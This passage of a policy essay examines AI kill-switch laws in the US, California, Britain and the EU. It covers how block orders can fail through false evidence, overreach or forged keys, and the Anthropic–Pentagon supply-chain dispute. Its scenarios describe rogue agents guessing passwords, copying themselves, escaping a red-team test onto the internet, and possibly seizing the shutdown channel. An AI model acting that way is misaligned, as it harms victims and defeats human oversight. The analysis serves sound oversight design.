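*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argues that no law requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. The bill is also meant to give the government a clear legal process, so that officials no longer have to stretch export law as they did in June. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares the switch to a car's brakes and argues that companies able to stop their agents can deploy them sooner. Lieu's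 office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll is good evidence of public support for a switch, but weaker evidence of support for giving one cabinet secretary control of it.

Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the break-in at Hugging Face and the problem with Anthropic's models. The bill might not have authorised an order in either case, based on what is now known.

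The bill might not have applied to the break-in, which began in a test, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended once the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. An order might have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but most of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased model.

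In June, a tester showed how to get around Fable's safeguards. Neither side claimed that the model had killed anyone, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. Unless officials read the definitions very loosely, no covered incident had occurred. Congress could fix both gaps by covering internal models and tests that escape, and by allowing a short, narrow order when there is strong evidence of imminent harm.

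The legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects more broadly to proposals of this kind. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), which he wrote with Lisa Klaassen, argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would use it. The Act also lists what an official may shut off, but relies on the word "proportionate" to settle whether an order should cover one account or an entire model. Frazier's criticism is strongest on when an order is justified, because a trivial loss of control can qualify under the Act while an imminent catastrophe may not.

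A commentator in CyberScoop objects to the compulsory off switch itself, comparing it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American device that gave the government access to encrypted phone calls and turned out to have a serious security flaw. The switch threatens the availability of AI systems that people depend on, rather than the privacy of calls. The comparison is less persuasive for companies that can already shut down their own services, because the bill would add an outside order to an existing switch.

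### Other bills in Congress

Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on September 24. It would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to his news release, published by Targeted News Service. Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417 among recent proposals to require a kill switch, and note that only some of these proposals would let government officials order a company to use its switch.

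Under a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, licensed private organisations would monitor the most powerful models and report to the government at least twice a year. If one of them found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. Having a judge decide makes a mistaken or political order less likely. A court process suits an unreleased product, but it would be slow against an agent that is already attacking someone.

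The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares it with two other major federal proposals. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three had become law as of December 4.

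These bills mostly concern whether a company may release a model. A regulator that approved a model in March would have little reason to look at purchasing-07 in September, because the agent is a new use of the same model.

The federal bills could also determine what states may do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

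### California's switch without an order

Two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The shutdown covered both training and use, including of modified versions that the developer still controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

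Under California's SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a judge for an injunction, but no official could have ordered a shutdown within the hour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Such a law would not cover a purchasing agent running on a small model, though that agent could also guess passwords.

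Newsom returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. In California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on September 18, he asked a state agency to study whether to require a kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced ones. An independent organisation would keep checking that the switch worked. The agency also had to consider adding loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must already report.

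Independent checking would improve on requiring a switch alone, because an untested switch may fail when needed. But California has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for approving the organisations that would do the checking. The recommendations came out on November 18, two days after the deadline. They are advice on amending state law, so no company has to install a switch until the legislature acts. The executive order gives nobody the power to order an AI system stopped.

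### Britain and the European Union

The British proposal was an amendment aimed at data centres. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch by mid-September. Its headline quotes the argument that a British switch would leave Britain exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States.

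That is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop a superintelligence abroad, but the switch could still be useful against an ordinary rogue agent in a British data centre, whoever built the model. The choice of target is a more serious weakness, because it would harm the data centre's other customers.

The European Union has legal powers to order an AI system stopped, though lawmakers designed them mainly for unsafe products. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez observes that the rule does not specify who may press the button, when they may press it, or what counts as a safe state.

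Article 79 covers AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A national authority first evaluates the system. If the system breaks the rules, the authority can tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system itself. This procedure would suit a faulty hiring program. It would probably not help the timber supplier, since guessing a company's passwords may not threaten anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights, and the attack would be over long before the deadline.

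Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. Although this is called a request, a developer that refuses can face a fine. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

The table compares the Commission's power with the American bill and the June letter.

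| | AI Kill Switch Act | June 2026 export letter | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in committee | Used, then lifted | In force |
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Who must obey | Large developers and providers | Anthropic | The model's developer |
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident | Officials' view that exports need a licence | The Commission finds action "necessary and appropriate" |
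| Narrowest target | An account, user or use pattern | Foreign nationals' access to two models | One model |
| Duration | No limit | 19 days until full access returned | No fixed limit |
| Court review | Federal appeals court, within 60 days | Limited by export law | EU courts |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison for wilful violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

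### Why the laws name models and companies

Lawmakers have practical reasons to target large developers. There are only a few of them, they can pay a fine, and officials know where they are, while nobody has a list of the world's agents. The developer of a closed model can also cut off every agent that relies on it, including copies.

The laws also reflect legislators' fear of large disasters. Ten deaths or $100 million of damage is a plausible threshold for a national emergency, while an attack on a few timber suppliers would be a police matter. But small incidents will probably be far more common, and an official whose main power is over whole models may have to either overreact or do nothing.

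Targeting developers also leaves out many of those who can stop an agent, such as the furniture maker and its cloud company. Perez argues that existing law is worst at handling this division of control, because stopping an agent at one point may leave it running at another.

Perez's history of stopping machines suggests that permission to stop something isn't enough either. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit worker stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, but none of the riders had the job of doing so.

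Perez therefore proposes that everyone in a position to halt an agent should have a duty to maintain a way of doing so. Under such a law, the furniture maker, the software firm and the cloud company would each need a tested procedure. Officials would also have emergency authority over infrastructure such as cloud services if the operator failed to act. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence, so they wouldn't have to rely on the company's own account.

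Under the proposal, essential services would also have fallbacks that don't depend on AI, because Perez expects some attempts to stop an AI system to fail or come too late. A hospital that could order supplies by phone would suffer less from a rogue purchasing agent, or from a mistaken order to stop a good one.

This plan covers purchasing-07 better than the AI Kill Switch Act does, but it would cost more. Every small business with an agent might need a stop procedure, an emergency contact and regular tests. A law could reduce that burden by requiring software firms and cloud companies to build the controls into their products, so the furniture maker would only have to know how to use them. It could also reserve the strictest duties for agents that can spend large sums or reach other companies' systems.

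### When the agent is in another country

Suppose the timber supplier is in Oregon, the furniture maker is in Sweden, the agent's server is in Singapore and its model belongs to a developer in California. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could order the Californian developer to suspend the furniture maker's account, if the developer was large enough and the incident qualified. The department could not send American officials to switch off the server in Singapore. Colgan and colleagues give computing outside American jurisdiction as one reason a power cut could fail to stop a rogue AI.

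The reach of an order therefore depends more on where the companies are than on where the agent is. If the model's developer were in China and had no American offices, bank accounts or customers, the US government could fine it but probably couldn't collect. The draft bill lets Homeland Security investigate abroad only as far as "applicable law" allows. The government could order American cloud and internet companies to cut off the agent, but only under a different law, because the bill covers companies that provide large AI systems.

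The EU can withdraw a foreign developer's product from the European market, which gives a large developer that wants to sell there a strong reason to comply. But withdrawal does not stop an agent elsewhere from attacking a European company over the internet, and it does little to deter a criminal who has no product to sell.

An order can also reach too far. The June letter, sent by one government to one American company, cut off European businesses within hours. CEPA reports that Europeans were angry. They had no part in the decision, and the letter gave them no right to appeal. A country that is home to the leading developers can stop agents worldwide, including harmless ones, while most other countries can stop only what runs or does business on their territory.

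Countries could instead agree to carry out one another's urgent requests. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, already requires each member country to keep a contact point available day and night. These contact points mainly help investigators preserve and collect evidence, and the convention doesn't oblige a country to shut down an AI agent at another's request. Under a similar arrangement for block orders, the American contact could send the supplier's login records to Singapore, where an official would check them and issue an order under local law. That official would be a second, independent authoriser, but the check would take time.

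The Swedish furniture maker could also have agreed by contract to obey a response network, wherever the network was based. A contract can be applied across borders more easily than a government's order. If the company broke the contract, however, the network would have to sue, and its main immediate remedy would be to expel the company.

Two countries might also issue conflicting orders. An American order might require the Californian developer to suspend an agent while a Swedish court ordered it to keep serving a hospital that used the same account. The developer could obey both if it could block the attack on the supplier and continue to serve the hospital. If it could not separate them, it would have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

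## Mistaken and forged orders

In the example so far, Purchasing-07 really was attacking the supplier, order 118 stopped only that agent, and two real authorisers had signed it. But the network might have sent a genuine order based on wrong evidence, for instance because the supplier had hired a firm to test its own login page. A genuine order might also have stopped more agents than intended, such as all ten that share a login. Or an attacker might have forged the order.

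A safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent another. The furniture maker's signature and replay checks catch a crude forgery, but they accept a mistaken order because its signatures are real. Better evidence prevents mistakes, but it doesn't stop an attacker who holds the signing keys and can sign an order without any evidence.

| Failure | How it arises | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
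| Wrong evidence | A misread log, a drill that looks real, or records that somebody has faked | An independent second check; the company's own logs |
| An order that does too much | A shared login, a loose description of the target, or a fault in the software that reads the order | A trial on a few systems first; a list of what depends on the agent |
| A forged order | Stolen keys, or control of the computers on which authorisers sign | A phone call to a known number; limits on what any order can do |

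### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. DHS OIG's *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), an inspector general's report, traces the alert to a surprise drill at the state's emergency agency. A supervisor played staff a recording that began and ended with "EXERCISE. EXERCISE. EXERCISE" but also contained the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The employee at the alert terminal, who later claimed to have believed the threat was real, sent a live warning. The agency didn't require anyone else to confirm it.

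The alert system delivered the message because the sender was genuine. At the time, 1,030 authorities could send alerts through it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the system, authenticates their messages but told the inspectors that its staff can't tell whether an alert is a mistake. A command channel, the route by which block orders reach companies, would have the same limit. The furniture maker can verify who sent order 118 and still not know whether purchasing-07 has attacked anyone.

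Officials discovered the mistake almost immediately. By 8:10 the state's adjutant general had confirmed with the US military that there was no missile, according to a statement that day from the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018). The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped it from reaching more people, and posted a denial on social media at 8:20. But people who had already received the alert got no correction on their phones until 8:45. Staff weren't sure how to issue one, so they called FEMA for advice, though they didn't need its permission. Nobody answered the first call. Federal investigators quoted by Maui Now blamed the delay largely on the agency's lack of preparation for a false alert.

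A response network could avoid much of that delay by drafting a release order with every block order, so that two authorisers would only have to sign it. It should also expect its phone lines to be busy. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) reports that calls from the public overwhelmed the Hawaiian agency, whose staff said they had not used the priority phone services available to them.

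The same investigation recommended separating live alerts from tests, having a second person validate high-impact alerts, and supervising surprise drills closely. The software should enforce the second person's approval. WGBH's *Who should warn the public of nuclear war* (2018) notes that at some agencies this approval is only a procedural rule, which a confused employee could break.

A false alarm can also do harm later. Fowlkes (2018) told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that the Hawaiian alert had damaged the credibility of future warnings. Similarly, a company that has lost a day's work to a mistaken block may hesitate to follow the next order, even if that one is right.

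People who receive a missile warning can look for confirmation before they act, but software might carry out a block order before anybody has read it. A mistaken block could therefore take effect more reliably than a mistaken warning. People may also have only minutes to take shelter from a missile, which is a reason to let one person send the alert. With purchasing-07, the network can impose a short hold while it gets a second opinion.

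### Evidence that somebody has faked

An attacker might deceive the network into blocking a legitimate agent. Suppose the timber supplier runs a defensive agent that looks for intruders and suspends stolen accounts. It opens many connections, reads other programs' logs and cancels credentials, all of which an intruder might also do. An attacker could provoke it into unusual activity, impersonate it, or send complaints that seem to come from several victims. If the network accepts this evidence, it will block the agent and leave the supplier without its protection.

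The case for using two checks is weaker if attackers can fake evidence. In the earlier example, an agent that failed both checks had about a 91 per cent chance of being rogue, but this assumed that harmless agents fail only by accident. If attackers also frame 10 harmless agents in every million so that they fail both checks, the chance falls to about 47 per cent.

Blocking a defensive agent also costs more, because intruders can get in during the block. If a block normally costs $2 million and the intruders would do another $20 million of damage, the probability of danger needed to justify the block rises from 4 to 44 per cent, which would make the order barely worth issuing.

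The network should look for evidence that an attacker couldn't easily produce, such as connection records from an internet provider. Five complaints that rely on the same log should count as one. Companies could also register their defensive agents in advance, so that staff phone the operator and start a replacement before blocking one. But registration shouldn't make an agent immune to blocking, because a hijacked defensive agent may have more access than any other program in the company.

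### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

A genuine instruction can do widespread damage by accident, as one from the security firm CrowdStrike did in 2024. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, the company sent customers' Windows computers new rules for detecting attacks, and the computers that loaded them crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of those affected ran critical services.

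CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to one of the new rules, which examined 21 pieces of information when the program that applied it received only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read memory outside its list, which crashed Windows. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the twenty-first place, so the program had never needed to read it. The tool that checked the rules before release didn't catch the error because it was also designed for 21.

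CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. About 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were online again by July 29, ten days after the update. Likewise, a response network could cancel a bad order within an hour, but its members might still spend days restarting their agents.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company already had a more cautious way to release software. It released new versions of its main program first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty rules went through a faster channel, meant for responding to new threats, which lacked those protections. Four earlier sets of rules of the same type had caused no trouble. The operators of an emergency channel for block orders would also be tempted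 to skip precautions, especially after a run of successes.

CrowdStrike's program works deep inside Windows, where a small fault can crash the whole computer. A block order only needs to tell a gateway to refuse one agent, and it would usually go to one company. An order telling every member to block any agent that fits a description, such as "more than 100 failed logins a minute", would be more like the CrowdStrike update. Even a narrow order needs testing, because the faulty update consisted of settings, not program code, and still crashed the software that read it.

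### Stolen authority to sign

In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and could produce certificates with real signatures. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, counted 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's websites. About 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99 per cent of them in Iran, sent requests to check the Google certificate, which suggests that somebody was intercepting Iranians' email.

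DigiNotar detected 128 of the false certificates on July 19 and revoked them. It found more over the next few days, but it had no record of the Google certificate, which the attackers had created on July 10. Its online checking service normally returned "good" for certificates that weren't in its records, so the Google certificate kept working until August 29, after an Iranian user reported a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar wasn't on its list of the authorities that Google used.

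An order forged with real keys would pass the furniture maker's signature checks in the same way. To catch it, the company would need information from elsewhere, such as its own logs or a call to the network on a number it already had. The network should also treat any order missing from its records as false. DigiNotar made the equivalent change to its checking service on September 1, more than six weeks after it found the first false certificates.

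DigiNotar's signing servers were physically very secure, but one username and a weak password gave access to all of them over the network. If a response network kept its seven authorisers' keys on servers like these, requiring four authorisers to approve an order would offer no more protection than that password.

Browser makers had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether because nobody knew how many false certificates existed. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, this caused serious trouble for many Dutch websites. DigiNotar soon went bankrupt. A similar attack that March had hit Comodo, which had about a quarter of the world market. ENISA suggests that a certificate authority that size might be too large to cut off.

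If a response network's keys leaked, then until it replaced them, its members would have to either obey orders that might be forged or ignore orders that might be real. Keeping a spare set of keys offline, which members already recognise, would shorten that period. The network would also have to disclose the leak immediately. DigiNotar didn't promptly tell its customers or the authorities about its breach, and ENISA argues that a quick report would have greatly limited the harm.

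Browsers at the time trusted about 600 authorities, any of which could vouch for any website. A response network with one small panel and a quorum should be harder to subvert. A forged block would also be easier to notice than intercepted email, since the agent would stop working. But a forged order to lift a block might go unnoticed, so the furniture maker should check release orders as carefully as block orders.

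### When thousands of companies share a channel

If a false order costs each company that obeys it $2 million, it costs $2 billion when 1,000 companies obey it. The harm could also grow faster than the number of companies. A furniture maker whose agent stops can have its staff phone suppliers, but suppliers might not be able to handle all the calls if a thousand companies' agents stopped on the same night. Attackers also have reason to put more effort into a channel that reaches more companies.

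Dividing the channel would reduce the largest loss that a single forged order could cause. Suppose one network serves 1,000 companies and has a 1 per cent chance each year of sending them all a forged order, with an expected loss of $20 million a year. Ten separate networks of 100 companies, each with the same 1 per cent chance, would have the same total expected loss, but they would almost never all fail in the same year. However, a small network might have less money for security, and its operators would see less of the evidence needed to spot a rogue agent.

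Companies can also depend on one another's systems without sharing a response network. A-Team Insight warns that trading, settlement and compliance systems in financial markets may share infrastructure, so a crude shutdown aimed at one AI system could interrupt all three. A more targeted shutdown requires someone to map those connections beforehand.

### What advisers tell businesses

The US government's June 2026 directive to Anthropic made a forced shutdown a practical concern for ordinary companies. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* calls it the first real activation of an AI kill switch and tells companies to pay for backups now. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* gives more detailed advice. A company that connects its agents directly to one developer's model can't redirect their work if the government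 orders that model offline, so the paper recommends routing requests through the company's own software, which can switch to another model, including one running on the company's own servers. Gartner sells advice on such matters, and its view that disruptions are highly probable is a forecast.

IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* also quotes a security executive who suggests mixing the newest models with older and downloadable ones. In Britain, NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that keeping a model in a British data centre doesn't prevent a technology company from switching it off remotely. Regulated businesses may also have a legal duty to withstand foreseeable disruptions.

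The furniture maker might prepare by testing purchasing-07 on a second model and keeping a list of suppliers' phone numbers. The testing matters because an agent that behaves well on one model may behave differently on another. The furniture maker would also have to repeat the tests whenever either model changes, which could be expensive for a small company.

A backup model can let a blocked agent keep working, however. If the company's software switches to the backup whenever the first model stops responding, it will also switch when the first model's developer has blocked purchasing-07 for attacking a supplier. The software therefore has to distinguish a block from an ordinary failure and apply the block to every model the agent can reach.

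### Defences and what they cost

Keeping orders narrow limits the damage from all three failures. The furniture maker's software could refuse any automatic order that doesn't name one agent and an expiry time. An even narrower option is to delay a single risky action while somebody looks at it. Axios lists this among the possible responses when Anthropic's monitoring detects suspicious behaviour. But narrow orders are slow against an agent that has made many copies of itself. Feldgoise and colleagues argue that a broader, more disruptive measure may be justified, depending on how far an incident has spread.

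Staged delivery can limit the damage from a faulty order that has to reach many companies. The network could send the order to 10 of 1,000 members, wait 15 minutes, send it to another 100, wait again and then send it to the rest. A fault that appeared immediately would affect 10 companies instead of 1,000. After its outage, CrowdStrike adopted similar stages with a waiting period at each one, and gave customers more control over when they receive updates. If it had sent the faulty update to 1 per cent of the affected computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

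The delay also helps a real attacker, because the agent could keep attacking the last 890 companies while they wait half an hour. The network could reduce this harm by starting with the companies under attack. Some faults take longer than 15 minutes to appear. If an order accidentally stops an agent that pays wages, people may not notice until payday.

A cap on the number of agents that can be stopped per hour would reduce the damage from an attacker who had stolen the keys. A cap on orders wouldn't work, because the attacker could put every agent into one order. Companies should also enforce their own caps, because an attacker who controlled the network's server could switch off a cap there. If the members' software together allowed 20 agents an hour to be stopped automatically, stopping the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board in the OpenAI incident would take 60 hours. The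 network would therefore need a way to exceed the cap, such as more approvals and a phone call to each company. An attacker could also use up the cap with trivial orders just before starting a real attack.

Keeping separate keys for holds, week-long blocks, releases and drills would limit what someone could do with one stolen key. The keys need to be on separate computers with separate passwords, and DigiNotar's experience shows that this is easy to neglect. Having several keys also makes the process more complex, so an authoriser woken at midnight might not find the right one. The Hawaiian agency lost half an hour partly because its staff didn't know which procedure to use.

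The furniture maker can also check an order against its own records before extending a block. If its logs show purchasing-07 sending thousands of login attempts to the supplier, the order is probably right. If they show no such attempts, the evidence may be wrong or the order forged. However, a hijacker might have altered the logs, and a company behind the attack would deny it. The furniture maker should therefore apply a short hold first and check its records during the hold. If it disputes the order, another authoriser should review it, but the dispute shouldn't cancel the order automatically.

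### Is the switch more dangerous than the agents?

Critics can argue that a central switch would be a better target for attackers than any rogue agent. A rogue agent may attack a few companies at a time, but whoever controls the channel could stop every member's agents, including those that defend the members. A rogue agent might also try to take over the channel.

This depends heavily on the design. In the earlier example with two independent checks, the network spent $22 million on blocks and prevented $490 million of harm, a gain of $468 million. Suppose that is a typical year and the network has 10,000 members. If a forger could stop one agent at every member, at $2 million each, one successful forgery would cost $20 billion, or more than 40 years of gains. The network would be worth having only if the chance of such a forgery stayed below about 2.3 per cent a year. But if the members'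 limits held the forger to 20 agents in total, the loss would be $40 million, and the network would still produce a net gain in a year with eleven forgeries. These numbers are invented, but under many other assumptions a forgery would still do far more damage through an unlimited channel than through a limited one.

Supporters can reply that powerful channels already exist, often with weaker protection. A security firm's update system crashed 8.5 million computers, though the firm had no legal power to give orders. The June directive reached Anthropic as a letter, and an order sent by letter or phone has no quorum requirement, public log or automatic expiry date. Refusing to build a protected channel would leave those routes open.

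That is a good argument for protecting emergency orders, but it doesn't show that a new channel would make anyone safer. A forged letter usually reaches one company, where a lawyer may question it, while an automatic channel could send a forged order to thousands before anybody reads it. If officials also kept sending letters, attackers would have another target. The new channel would therefore have to replace the informal ones, and companies would have to refuse any emergency order that arrived another way unless they could confirm it independently. Common standards would make that easier. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress on September 15, would have the US standards agency develop standards and guidelines for controlling agents (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*).

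The critics' argument is much stronger against a central switch for full shutdowns. A limit of 20 agents offers no protection when a single order can turn off a model that thousands of businesses use. Such an order should never take effect automatically. The developer's staff should first confirm it with several authorisers, using contact details they already hold, even though a real emergency would continue in the meantime.

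## Abuse by governments, companies and rivals

An order can be an abuse even if it names the right agent and carries genuine signatures. Suppose a minister wants purchasing-07 blocked because the furniture maker's owner paid for an opponent's campaign. The company's software would accept the order because it checks who sent it but not why.

Governments have the most obvious opportunity to abuse a kill switch. But a supplier could also disable a customer's agents, a company could file false reports to get a competitor's agents blocked, and an official could shut down the AI systems that other people use to monitor them.

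### The record of internet shutdowns

A government can silence its critics by cutting off a service, and it gains most from doing so when the public most needs the service. Governments have little history of ordering individual AI agents blocked, but they have been shutting down the internet for years. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Some cut off a whole region, while others blocked a single platform such as WhatsApp. Myanmar and India accounted for about half of them.

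Officials who explain a shutdown typically cite public order, false rumours or cheating in school exams, but many give no explanation. Rosson and Anthonio link 125 of the 2025 shutdowns to armed conflict and 64 to protests, and find that the authorities publicly acknowledged only 33 per cent of the protest shutdowns. They also count 70 shutdowns that coincided with grave abuses, such as murder or torture, in the same place. The overlap is consistent with governments using shutdowns to hide violence, though it doesn't prove the motive in each case. In Tamu, a town in Myanmar, people learned to run for underground shelters when their phones lost signal, because air strikes often followed.

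Emergency measures also tended to last and spread. Seventy-five shutdowns continued from 2025 into 2026. When people turned to satellite internet, the authorities and armed groups cut that off too, 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024.

Rosson and Anthonio wrote their report for Access Now, a group that campaigns against all shutdowns, and they didn't try to separate justified shutdowns from unjustified ones in their count. A shutdown is also much less targeted than an order against one agent. We therefore can't use their figures to estimate how often officials would abuse a block order. The figures do show that an emergency power can become routine, since at least one shutdown was in force somewhere on every day of 2025.

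Courts and international bodies have objected to internet shutdowns, usually long after they happened. The UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruption of the internet in 2016 (Internet Society, 2026). In 2025 West Africa's regional court ruled that Senegal acted unlawfully when it cut off the internet in 2023. India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that officials must publish their shutdown orders and can't suspend the internet indefinitely, but India still had 65 shutdowns in 2025. A block order that expires automatically protects better against abuse than one that lasts until a court ends it, provided that officials can't simply reissue it.

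### How the Pentagon cut off Anthropic

A government can also use a security power to punish a company. The best-documented AI case concerns Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department told its offices and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. No official ordered the models shut down, but the instruction had much the same effect on any agent that ran on Claude inside the department.

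The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the department asked for new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight autonomously and that existing law hadn't anticipated how AI could be used for surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

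On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without its restrictions. If the company refused, he said, he would either designate it a risk to the department's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was therefore treating Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

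The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The department also said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it for permission before making an exception to its restrictions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues more broadly that a military can't plan confidently if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system.

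Anthropic replied that it couldn't see, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the department had installed it. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic didn't object to the operation. Anthropic believed officials were punishing it for criticising them in public.

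The department soon changed its argument. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might "shut off" Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he warned only that a future version might contain something harmful.

### Two courts, two laws

The department had made two designations under different laws, so two courts reviewed them. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied partly on the timing and on what the officials had said. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, the day after the formal designation, he had emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

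Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. She held that Anthropic didn't fit that description, and she set the designation aside.

In the other ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit appeals panel voted two to one for the government on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this case depended on a broader law from 2018. The majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product and so deny its use to the government. The person doesn't need a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

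Anthropic told the court that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. A developer's continuing influence over its models can therefore count as a security risk even if the developer can't alter the copies already in use. On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

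Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeal judges said they did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and the government had argued that the two designations were separate actions. But the courts drew different conclusions about motive from largely the same events.

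The appeal ruling gives officials broad discretion. Nearly every AI developer trains new versions, so the majority's definition could cover nearly every AI supplier, and the secretary would choose which ones to exclude. CCIA, a technology trade group, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In the government's favour, any buyer may refuse a product whose terms it dislikes. A Lawfare analysis accepts the department's worry about relying on Anthropic but argues that the designation went beyond what the law allows.

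On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

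### Safeguards that existed on paper

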